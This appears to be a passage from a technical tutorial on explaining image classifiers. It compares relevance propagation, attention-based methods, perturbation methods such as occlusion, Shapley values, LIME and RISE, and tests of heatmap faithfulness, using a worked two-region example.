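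| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | Multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ | 1.875, 0.625, −1.5 | 1 |

The epsilon rule absorbs some relevance, mainly at neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, so the heatmap adds up to less than the score. The alpha-beta rule keeps the total if α − β = 1 and each neuron has contributions of both signs. It also lets the user decide how much evidence against the class to show. (The 2015 paper writes β with the opposite sign, so its condition is α + β = 1.) The gamma rule reduces noise by favouring positive contributions, and it approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows.

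Samek and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 give sharp heatmaps for a wide range of networks, but that no single rule suits every model. The choice of rule often depends on the type of layer. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) uses the epsilon rule for the linear layers of language models and the gamma rule for those of vision transformers, where heatmaps are much noisier. Functions with one input and one output, such as the ReLU, pass their relevance on unchanged.

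The balance between positive and negative areas in a heatmap therefore depends partly on the user's settings. A z⁺ heatmap of a positive score has no negative areas, even if the image contains evidence against the class.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The original rules were mostly heuristic. Montavon and colleagues looked for a justification in the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear one. They expand the score around a root point x̃, an image similar to x that scores 0. If f detects buildings, x̃ could be the same photograph with the building blurred. The relevance of pixel p is then

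Rₚ = (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) × (xₚ − x̃ₚ).

This rarely works for a whole network. The search for a nearby root is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues also point out that the root can look just like the original image to a person, in which case the difference between the two images explains nothing.

Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a small expansion for each neuron, where a root is easy to find. For a ReLU neuron, one option is to shrink all positively contributing inputs by the same fraction until the output is almost zero. The neuron in the table has an output of 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. Shrinking the contributions 3 and 1 by a quarter gives 2.25 and 0.75, which together cancel the −3. The amounts removed, 0.75 and 0.25, are the two inputs' relevances under the z⁺ rule.

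The argument assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, which Samek and colleagues show is only approximately true below the top layer. It also depends on shrinking only the positive inputs, so it justifies the z⁺ rule but not the general alpha-beta rule.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the whole alpha-beta family of rules for ReLU networks from a game in which two players choose a route from the output back to the pixels. The turn passes to the opponent at each negative weight, and a neuron's relevance depends on how much weight the routes through it carry. The derivation gives the rules a common meaning, but the user still has to choose α and β.

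### DeepLIFT

Unlike LRP, DeepLIFT, introduced in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), needs a second image as a baseline, which it calls the reference. It runs the network on both images and explains the difference between their scores. The contributions of each neuron's inputs add up to the difference between that neuron's activations on the two images.

In a linear layer, an input's contribution is its weight times the change in its value. For a ReLU, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) proposes the Rescale rule, which replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two changes:

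m = (change in output) / (change in input).

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes a further rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Biases get no share of the score because they are the same in both runs and cancel out.

The two-region classifier, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.6h − 0.9t), shows how the Rescale rule deals with saturation. The reference is the image with both regions masked. When both become visible, the hidden neuron's input falls from 1 to −0.5 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so m is 1/1.5, or 2/3. The horse accounts for 0.6 of the fall in the input and the tag for 0.9. Their contributions to the score are therefore 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

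These are the same values that Integrated Gradients gave, because with a single hidden neuron the ratio m equals the average slope along the straight path from the baseline to the image. In a deep network the two methods can disagree, but DeepLIFT avoids computing gradients at many points along the path.

### Does it matter how the network is written?

LRP gives a very different result for the same classifier. When both regions are visible, the hidden neuron contributes 0 to the output neuron, so the whole score comes from the output neuron's bias of 1. The bias therefore takes all the relevance, and both regions get 0. None of the modified rules changes this, because they all multiply by the contribution of 0.

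The same function can also be written in another way. With s = 0.6h + 0.9t,

f = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

has the same value as before for every h and t between 0 and 1. This network has two hidden neurons. When both regions are visible, s is 1.5, so the two neurons output 1.5 and 0.5, and their relevances are 1.5 and −0.5.

The neuron for ReLU(s) has no bias and passes 0.6 to the horse and 0.9 to the tag. The neuron for ReLU(s − 1) has a bias of −1. If this bias retains its share of the relevance, the neuron passes −0.6 to the horse and −0.9 to the tag, so both regions get 0 again. But many users do not want to lose relevance to a bias. If they divide the bias's share among the inputs in proportion to the inputs' contributions, this neuron passes on −0.2 and −0.3 instead, which leaves 0.4 for the horse and 0.6 for the tag.

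Achtibat and colleagues mention that the bias's share could instead be divided equally among the inputs. The table shows the results for horse and tag in both versions.

| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP, bias keeps its share | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Basic LRP, bias's share passed on in proportion | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Basic LRP, bias's share divided equally | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |
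| z⁺ rule | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |

The first row is the same in both columns because, in a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same numbers as gradient times input. The basic rule therefore has the same problem with saturation. The values in the next three rows depend on how the function is written.

This is the main theoretical objection to LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues raised it when they proposed Integrated Gradients, because LRP violates their axiom of implementation invariance. They also raised it against DeepLIFT, because the agreement in the last row is not guaranteed for larger networks. The objection matters in practice because engineers often merge a normalization layer into the convolution before it to save time, which leaves every score unchanged but can change the relevance.

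Defenders of LRP can reply that it explains a computation, and that two different computations may warrant different explanations even if their results agree. A developer who wants to know which neurons to inspect needs information about that particular network. *Playing the Network Backward* offers some support for this view. It measures the distance between two networks' backward calculations instead of comparing their heatmaps. When a trained network's weights were replaced with random numbers, layer by layer, this distance revealed the change even where the heatmaps stayed similar.

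The reply is convincing for questions about neurons, but much less so for questions about which region the score depended on. In both versions of the network, masking the tag lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, so a relevance of 0 for the tag is misleading.

### Attention weights and rollout

Vision transformers contain numbers that look like a ready-made heatmap. In an attention layer, the network computes three vectors for each patch, called the query, the key and the value. With these vectors as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

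A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV,

where d is the length of a query vector. The softmax function, softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ), turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Row i of A therefore shows how much patch i takes in from every other patch. A layer usually runs several such computations, or heads, in parallel.

Attention weights do not explain the decision. Achtibat and colleagues note that they are not specific to a class and do not account for the rest of the model. A photograph of a horse and a cart has the same attention weights whether the user asks about "horse" or "cart". The weights also leave out the value vectors, so a patch can have a large weight and still add almost nothing. Because they are never negative, they can't show evidence against a class.

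The weights of a single layer have another problem, which is that patches have already exchanged information in earlier layers. Attention rollout, proposed by Abnar and Zuidema in 2020, accounts for this by multiplying the layers together:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}, with R₀ = I.

Here A_L is the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over the heads. The identity matrix I represents the connection that carries each patch's vector past the attention step. The heatmap is the final matrix's row for the class token, the extra vector that the network uses to compute the scores.

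Suppose a two-layer transformer has a class token, a horse patch and a tag patch. In layer 1, the class token and the horse patch each attend half to the horse and half to the tag, and the tag patch attends only to itself. In layer 2, the class token attends only to the horse patch. The last layer's attention weights alone would give the tag a score of 0. Rollout gives the class token 0.25, the horse 0.5 and the tag 0.25. The tag's score is above 0 because the vectors that layer 2 combines already contain information from the tag.

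Rollout is still the same for every class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed this in 2021 by weighting the attention with gradients of the class score. For each layer they compute

Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R_A)⁺,

where ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, R_A is the relevance of those weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. They then multiply the matrices of all layers, as in rollout.

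According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the method aims to preserve the total relevance as it passes back through the layers. Achtibat and colleagues object that multiplying the gradient by the relevance yields something closer to a mean squared relevance, so the result does not divide up the score. A second version from the same team replaces R_A with the attention weights. Like the first, it discards evidence against the class.

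Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, weight rollout by a Grad-CAM heatmap instead. They rescale the heatmap so that each patch i has a value dᵢ between 0 and 1, and set the class token's value to 1. They then multiply each entry of A + I by dᵢdⱼ and rescale each row to add up to 1. The two factors are meant to favour exchanges between patches that both matter to the class, but only dⱼ has an effect, because dᵢ is the same throughout row i and the rescaling cancels it whenever it isn't zero. The final heatmap is specific to a class, but it depends on Grad-CAM having found the right patches.

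### Relevance rules for transformers

LRP can include the parts of a transformer that rollout leaves out, but it needs new rules for three operations that the earlier ones handle poorly: the softmax, the product of two quantities that both depend on the image, and layer normalization. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A linear approximation of this division at the actual input assigns nearly all the relevance to a bias term.

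*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons for unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the divisor in the normalization as constants. Relevance then flows only through the value vectors. This is simple and stable, but it does not explain why the network attended to a patch. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

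AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. For a product of two factors, each factor gets half. If an attention weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 2, the product is 1.2, and with a relevance of 1.2 the weight and the value get 0.6 each. The justification is that the product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither deserves more credit. For the matrix product O = AV, this gives the attention weight Aⱼᵢ the relevance

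R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ × R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε).

For the softmax, they use a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ),

where xᵢ is an input of the softmax, sᵢ is the corresponding output, and R′ᵢ is the relevance of that output. Take a softmax with the inputs 1.1 and 0, whose outputs are about 0.75 and 0.25, and let the first output have a relevance of 0.4 and the second 0. The first input gets 1.1 × (0.4 − 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.11 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.29 goes to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss on the grounds that a softmax produces non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs can't account for everything.

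For image classifiers, the rule for linear layers may matter more than the attention rules. In one test on a vision transformer, switching CP-LRP from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised its faithfulness score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19.

All these rules start from the patch vectors after the network has added a code for each patch's position. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored this code, which violates conservation and loses the relevance of position.

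### Windowed and linear attention

Many newer vision transformers do not let every patch attend to every other patch. The Swin transformer restricts attention to small windows, shifts the windows between layers, and merges groups of four neighbouring patches into one. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which has no softmax. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues reported that the published AttnLRP software had no specific rules for either design. Rollout did not apply either, because these networks have no class token that attends to the whole image. Both methods were defined for only one of the seven vision transformers in their benchmark.

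Researchers can write rules by hand for a single network, as *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) did for a weather model based on Swin. Its rules include a step that moves relevance back to its original position after each window shift, so the heatmap stays aligned with the map of the Earth. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a more general approach by attaching rules to the basic operations that the software records during the forward pass, rather than to whole layers.

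Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, followed up on the August benchmark a month later. They observe that the newer attention designs mostly rearrange four types of operation, so four rules are enough:

- Linear maps use the gamma rule. Merging four patches counts as a linear map, because the network joins their vectors and multiplies the result by a weight matrix.
- In products of two image-dependent quantities, one factor is held constant and the other gets all the relevance.
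- In normalization and gating, the divisor or gate is held constant.
- Operations that only move values around, such as shifting windows, move the relevance back.

Without these rules, the relevance can vanish. If doubling all inputs of a normalization leaves its output unchanged, then the inputs times their gradients add up to zero. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five newer transformers without adding rules, the pixel relevance summed to zero on four and to about three times the score on Swin. The heatmaps still tended to peak on the object, so looking at them did not reveal the error. Comparing the sum with the score reveals it and takes almost no extra time.

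HiLRP avoids both failures, but its heatmaps do not add up to the score either. The pixel relevance came to 77% of the score on Swin and 13% on the smaller of two EfficientViT models. The operations between patch vectors conserve relevance exactly, and most of the deviation comes from using the gamma rule in the first layers. A HiLRP heatmap for that EfficientViT can show which regions got more relevance than others, but it does not divide up the whole score.

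HiLRP also gives up some sharpness for better conservation by using the CP-LRP rule for attention. In a comparison of attention rules, CP-LRP retained 82% of the relevance and AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 29%, although AttnLRP's rule placed more of its peaks on the object in a standard vision transformer. MobileViT-v2, which mixes convolutions and attention, remains outside the four types because one of its normalization steps subtracts an average over the entire image, which makes every position depend on all the others.

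## Hiding parts of the image and measuring the change

Relevance rules need access to a network's layers, and researchers have to extend them for new designs. Someone who can only submit images and read the scores can still hide part of an image and see how the score changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that work this way. Each method is defined by how it removes part of the input, which output it observes, and how it summarizes the results as an explanation.

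Showing or hiding each of the two regions gives four images to test. The two-region classifier scores 0 with both regions hidden, 0.6 with only the horse visible, 0.9 with only the tag visible, and 1 with both visible. The methods below give different results because they combine these four scores differently.

### Sliding a patch over the image

The simplest method is occlusion. To check whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the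 class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore does not show that the decision depends on that response.

In the two-region classifier, hiding the horse lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, and hiding the tag lowers it to 0.6, so occlusion assigns 0.1 to the horse and 0.4 to the tag. These add up to 0.5, but hiding both regions lowers the score by 1.

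The sum is too small because occlusion hides each region while the other stays visible. The tag alone gives a score of 0.9, so it makes up for most of the missing horse, and the horse makes up for part of the missing tag. If either region alone were enough for a score of 1, occlusion would give 0 to both, and a reader might conclude that neither mattered. The value of 0.1 correctly measures the effect of hiding only the horse, but it understates the evidence that the horse region provides.

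The heatmap also depends on the size of the patch. Suppose a smaller patch covers half of the horse at a time, and each half adds 0.3 to the weighted sum of the visible regions. Hiding one half leaves 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, which still exceeds the level at which the score stops rising, so both halves get 0 and the horse doesn't appear in the heatmap. Hiding the horse and the tag together would produce the full drop of 1, but if the tag is in a far corner, a patch large enough to cover both would hide most of the photograph.

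Selvaraju and colleagues tried square patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged, from how the heatmaps looked, that 35 pixels was a good compromise between sharp and smooth. But a patch has to be large enough to hide a whole cue, and the user usually does not know its size in advance.

### Shapley values

Uncovering the horse first gives it 0.6 of the score, and uncovering it second gives it 0.1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, is the average over all possible orders. The horse gets (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 and the tag gets (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, which add up to 1. For n regions, the value of region i is

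φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of regions that do not include i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for approximating these values. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties:

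- Local accuracy: this is the completeness axiom that Integrated Gradients also satisfies.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a region's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of the other regions, its attribution does not fall.

The split differs from the 0.4 and 0.6 given by Integrated Gradients, which fades both regions in together, because the Shapley calculation switches each region fully on or off.

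Averaging over orders reduces the problem of cues that can replace each other, because each cue sometimes comes first. If the horse is split into two halves, each half gets about 0.17 and the tag gets about 0.67. The split changes the tag's share slightly, but the horse still gets a share.

The exact calculation requires testing every combination of hidden and visible regions, and fifty regions have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At 1,000 images per second, this would take roughly 36,000 years, while occlusion would need only 51 runs. Users therefore sample, most directly by drawing some random orders of the regions and averaging each region's effect over them. In the two-region classifier, a single order gives the horse either 0.6 or 0.1, so an estimate from a few orders can be far from the exact value of 0.35.

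### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the classifier with a linear model that only has to be accurate near one image. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe the steps of the standard implementation:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make copies of the image, typically 1,000, and hide a random selection of superpixels in each.
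3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Run the classifier on every copy.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible superpixels.

The linear model is g(z) = b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies. The proximity weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width the user chooses. The coefficients aᵢ form the heatmap.

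With four equally weighted masks, the fit for the two-region classifier is

g = 0.125 + 0.35h + 0.65t.

Each coefficient is the effect of uncovering one region, averaged over the case where the other region is hidden and the case where it is visible, so it equals that region's Shapley value. The linear model predicts 1.125 for the full image and is off by 0.125 on all four scores, because no linear model can reproduce the cap at 1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how well the linear model fits, since a poor fit is a sign that the classifier is strongly non-linear even near this image.

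With a third region, the coefficients no longer match the Shapley values, because the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the case where both other regions are hidden, while equally weighted masks give it 1/4. Even with two regions, the coefficients differ from the Shapley values when proximity weights are used. If the full image has a weight of 1, images with one hidden region 0.5 and the empty image 0.25, the coefficients become about 0.27 and 0.57. As the weights concentrate further on the full image, the coefficients approach the occlusion values of 0.1 and 0.4. The choice of σ therefore determines how strongly LIME, like occlusion, understates replaceable cues.

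Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make such a fit return exact Shapley values if it includes every mask, and called the method Kernel SHAP. A mask with k of n regions visible gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of n. With four regions, a mask that shows one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a mask that shows two has 0.125. The fully hidden and fully visible images have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match them exactly. In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that regression with these weights estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of orders.

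Superpixels also limit what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The cue is the colour of the whole picture, so no selection of superpixels can describe it.

### RISE

RISE avoids superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average score of randomly masked images in which that pixel is visible. A program estimates it from N masks:

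S(p) ≈ [f(I ⊙ M₁)M₁(p) + … + f(I ⊙ M_N)M_N(p)] / (N × E[M]),

where I ⊙ Mⱼ is the image darkened by mask j, Mⱼ(p) is the mask's value at pixel p, and E[M] is the average mask value. Each mask starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the program keeps each cell with a probability of one half. It then enlarges the grid with smooth transitions and shifts it by a random amount. Coarse masks leave fewer combinations to sample, and their soft edges are less likely to confuse the network than thousands of isolated black pixels.

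For one photograph of sheep, a network predicted both "sheep" and "cow". The RISE heatmaps showed that the evidence for "sheep" came from a white animal and the evidence for "cow" from a black one.

For the two-region classifier, the average score is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 when the horse is visible and (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95 when the tag is. These averages don't divide the full image's score between the regions. A third region with no effect would get 0.625, the average over all four combinations, so the horse's 0.8 has to be compared with 0.625 rather than 0. Subtracting the average score when a region is hidden, 0.45 for the horse and 0.3 for the tag, gives 0.35 and 0.65 again.

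### Searching for the smallest mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one informative mask instead of averaging over many. Their deletion game looks for the smallest area whose removal destroys the score, and their preservation game for the smallest area that is enough to keep it:

- Deletion: minimize λ × (hidden area) + score.
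- Preservation: minimize λ × (visible area) − score.

λ is the penalty for each unit of area. The table shows both quantities for the two-region classifier with λ = 0.3, if each region counts as one unit and is either fully visible or fully hidden.

| Hidden | Deletion | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −0.4 |
| Horse | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Tag | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0 |

The best deletion hides both regions, while the best preservation keeps only the tag. No value of λ makes hiding the tag alone the best deletion, because that beats hiding nothing only if λ is below 0.4 and beats hiding both only if λ is above 0.6. The deletion game finds cues that occlusion understates, but its mask doesn't rank them. The preservation game can leave out a cue that another one makes unnecessary.

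On real photographs, Fong and Vedaldi let the mask take values between 0 and 1 and improved it over 300 rounds of gradient descent. The method therefore needs the classifier's gradients, unlike the others in this section. Without further constraints, the search produced masks that changed the classifier's output by adding artifacts instead of hiding the evidence it used. In a photograph of a cup, the mask created swirls along the rim, and in another picture it added sharp patterns to the sky instead of removing the pole in the foreground. To prevent this, they optimized a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalized abrupt changes in it, and shifted the image slightly at random during the search.

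The result can still vary between runs. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) repeated a related search for pixels whose removal would raise a class's score, and obtained different masks for the same image.

### Cost and variation between runs

The methods differ widely in the number of times they run the classifier.

| Method | Typical runs per image | Result for horse, tag |
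|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64-pixel patch moved in steps of 8 | 441 | 0.1, 0.4 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.35, 0.65 (equal weights) |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.8, 0.95 |
| Optimized mask | 300, each with a backward pass | Hide both, or keep the tag |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ for n regions | 0.35, 0.65 |

Faster hardware has made these numbers less of a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network in 2016, while Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds for a later version of that network.

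Random masks also introduce random error, and halving it takes four times as many masks. In the two-region classifier, the horse's RISE value of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.09 with 100 masks and 0.01 with 8,000. Petsiuk and colleagues still found background noise in some heatmaps, especially for photographs with objects of different sizes.

Lindl and colleagues computed ten LIME explanations for each of 100 photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed and drawing new masks each time. The ten rankings of the top superpixels had an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 is perfect agreement. Users should therefore not read much into the order of two superpixels with nearly equal values.

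Small changes to the photograph also alter some methods' heatmaps more than others. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, RISE produced more stable heatmaps than occlusion or LIME on all eight networks, and LIME's were the least stable of the three.

These methods can be applied to new network designs without new rules. On the larger EfficientViT, the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the box around the object in 55% of photographs, less often than the 61% expected of a random point. The figure was 78% for RISE, 88% for occlusion and 90% for LIME. These results measure localization, not faithfulness, but they suggest that the network's linear attention disrupts these methods less than it disrupts Grad-CAM.

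### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

In the two-region classifier, a hidden region has the value 0. A convolutional network has no such value for a missing part of a photograph, so the hidden pixels need replacement values, which also affect the network's output.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured this effect by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more squares, the predictions of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". When a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with what was still visible. A fall in the score may therefore come from the pattern of black squares rather than the loss of evidence.

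The filler colour affects the explanations. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight filler colours, the top regions for any two colours agreed barely more than those of randomly generated explanations.

The fillers now in use rest on different assumptions.

| Filler | Typical use | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | Occlusion, RISE | A flat colour is not evidence for any class | Edges and shapes of the mask look like objects |
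| Average colour of the superpixel | LIME | The evidence lies in the texture, not in the colour or outline | The colour or outline gives the content away |
| Blur | Optimized masks | The evidence lies in fine detail | The network recognizes the blurred content |
| Generated background | Newer versions of LIME | The new content removes the cue and adds no other | The generator restores the hidden object |
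| Omitted patches | Vision transformers | The network copes with an incomplete set of patches | Not every design accepts such a set |

Petsiuk and colleagues give examples of two of these failures. A classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a flat background as a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp outline, but a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

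Vision transformers can work without fillers, because the program can leave out the vectors of the hidden patches. Jain and colleagues found that a standard vision transformer then mostly kept its prediction, or changed it to a related class, even when large parts of the image were missing. This is harder with Swin and other designs that merge neighbouring patches. Training convolutional networks with half of the squares blacked out greatly reduced the bias, but the explanation then describes the retrained network, which may not rely on the same cues as the original.

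Another approach is to paint a plausible background over the hidden region. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced this for LIME, and according to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers in medical imaging use it to replace lesions with healthy tissue. Lindl and colleagues recently combined LIME with LaMa, a newer painting network that produces more realistic content. In their test on a photograph of a band-aid, LIME ranked the band-aid first with LaMa but not with any of the eight simple fillers they had tried before it.

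They also compared the internal features that real and altered photographs produced in a classifier. The distance was 30.5 for LIME's average colours and 6.7 for LaMa. It was 56.5 for the painting network used in 2019, so a generated background is not always more realistic than a flat colour. LaMa also improved the explanations on a score that is higher when a small highlighted area is enough for the classifier to recognise the class, but the average gain was small compared with the differences between photographs. With LaMa, an explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.4, and the rankings agreed slightly less between runs (0.852). One likely reason for the lower agreement is that what LaMa paints in a superpixel depends on which others are hidden.

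A good generator can also restore the object that was removed. When a mask left the rims of three rose hips visible, LaMa painted the rose hips back in. With the mask extended by 8 pixels, LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a similar case with a more powerful generator. Two heatmaps marked very different pixels for removal, but the generator rebuilt essentially the same picture both times, so the classifier's response was no help in telling the heatmaps apart.

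The choice of filler depends on what "absent" should mean, and researchers disagree about this. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions: a fixed reference value, values drawn without regard to the visible part, and values drawn to fit the visible part. Covert and colleagues argue for the third because it is the only one consistent with the axioms of probability. Generated backgrounds approximate this third definition.

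The third definition can make shortcuts harder to find, as the two-region classifier shows. Suppose that half of all photographs contain both a horse and a tag, and the other half contain neither. If only the horse is visible, the hidden region must contain the tag, so the expected score is 1. The same holds if only the tag is visible. With nothing visible, the expected score is 0.5, so each region has a Shapley value of 0.25. A classifier that ignored the horse completely and scored 1 for any tag would get the same two values, because this definition measures what a region reveals about the score, given how photographs usually look. A fixed reference distinguishes the two classifiers, giving the horse 0.35 in the original classifier and 0 in the one that ignores it, but it requires testing images that never occur in the collection.

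## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the classifier

The methods described so far have given the horse region values of 0, 0.1, 0.35 or 0.4 for the same photograph and classifier. A reader can check these values against the table of all four scores of the two-region classifier. No such table exists for a real network, and nobody can supply the correct heatmap for comparison without already knowing what the network relies on.

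A person's impression of a heatmap is a poor substitute for testing whether it reflects the classifier. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. A mask that covers the whole digit looks like a good heatmap, but it doesn't show what distinguishes a 3 from an 8 or a 9, such as the missing stroke on the left. Similarly, a heatmap that covered only the horse would look convincing but hide the classifier's reliance on the tag.

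Researchers therefore change the image, the training data or the network, and check whether the heatmap fits the effect of the change.

### Hiding the highlighted regions first

If a heatmap ranks regions correctly, hiding the top-ranked ones should lower the score quickly. Bach and colleagues had tested this by flipping single black or white pixels, and Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs:

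1. Rank small regions of the image by their heatmap values.
2. Replace the top region with random pixel values and record the score.
3. Continue down the ranking without restoring the earlier regions.
4. Average the loss of score over all steps and all images.

For one image and L steps, the result is

AOPC = [(f₀ − f₀) + (f₀ − f₁) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] / (L + 1),

where f₀ is the original score and fₖ is the score after k replacements. The abbreviation stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger value is better.

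A deletion curve plots the same scores against the share of the image that is hidden, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the top-ranked regions first, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both measures with RISE. The table shows both areas for the two-region classifier, calculated by joining the points with straight lines.

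| Order | Deletion scores | Deletion area | Insertion scores | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag first | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.70 |
| Horse first | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.70 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.55 |

Both measures correctly favour the heatmap that ranks the tag first, but they depend only on the ranking. Occlusion (0.1 for the horse and 0.4 for the tag), Integrated Gradients (0.4 and 0.6) and Shapley values (0.35 and 0.65) all rank the tag first, so they all get a deletion area of 0.55. A heatmap with 0.01 for the horse and 0.99 for the tag would get the same. The test can show that a ranking is wrong, but not how much of the score should be attributed to the horse.

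Samek and colleagues ran their version on 5,040 images from each of three photo collections. They replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, or 15.7% of its area. On all three collections, the score fell fastest when they replaced regions in the order given by LRP heatmaps, followed by those of the deconvolutional network. All five authors had helped to develop LRP, although the test doesn't use LRP's conservation rule. On one collection, gradient heatmaps did worse than a random order. The network had been trained on a different collection, and the authors suspect that its derivatives are less meaningful for unfamiliar images.

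The main weakness of the test is that altering an image also makes it unfamiliar to the classifier. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

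### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues made this retraining part of the test, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, highest-ranked first, with the average colour, and train networks from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy means that the heatmaps located more of the useful information.

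They first tried this on artificial data with 16 variables, only four of which carried information about the label, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless variables first. When they removed variables in that order without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless variables were gone, then fell.

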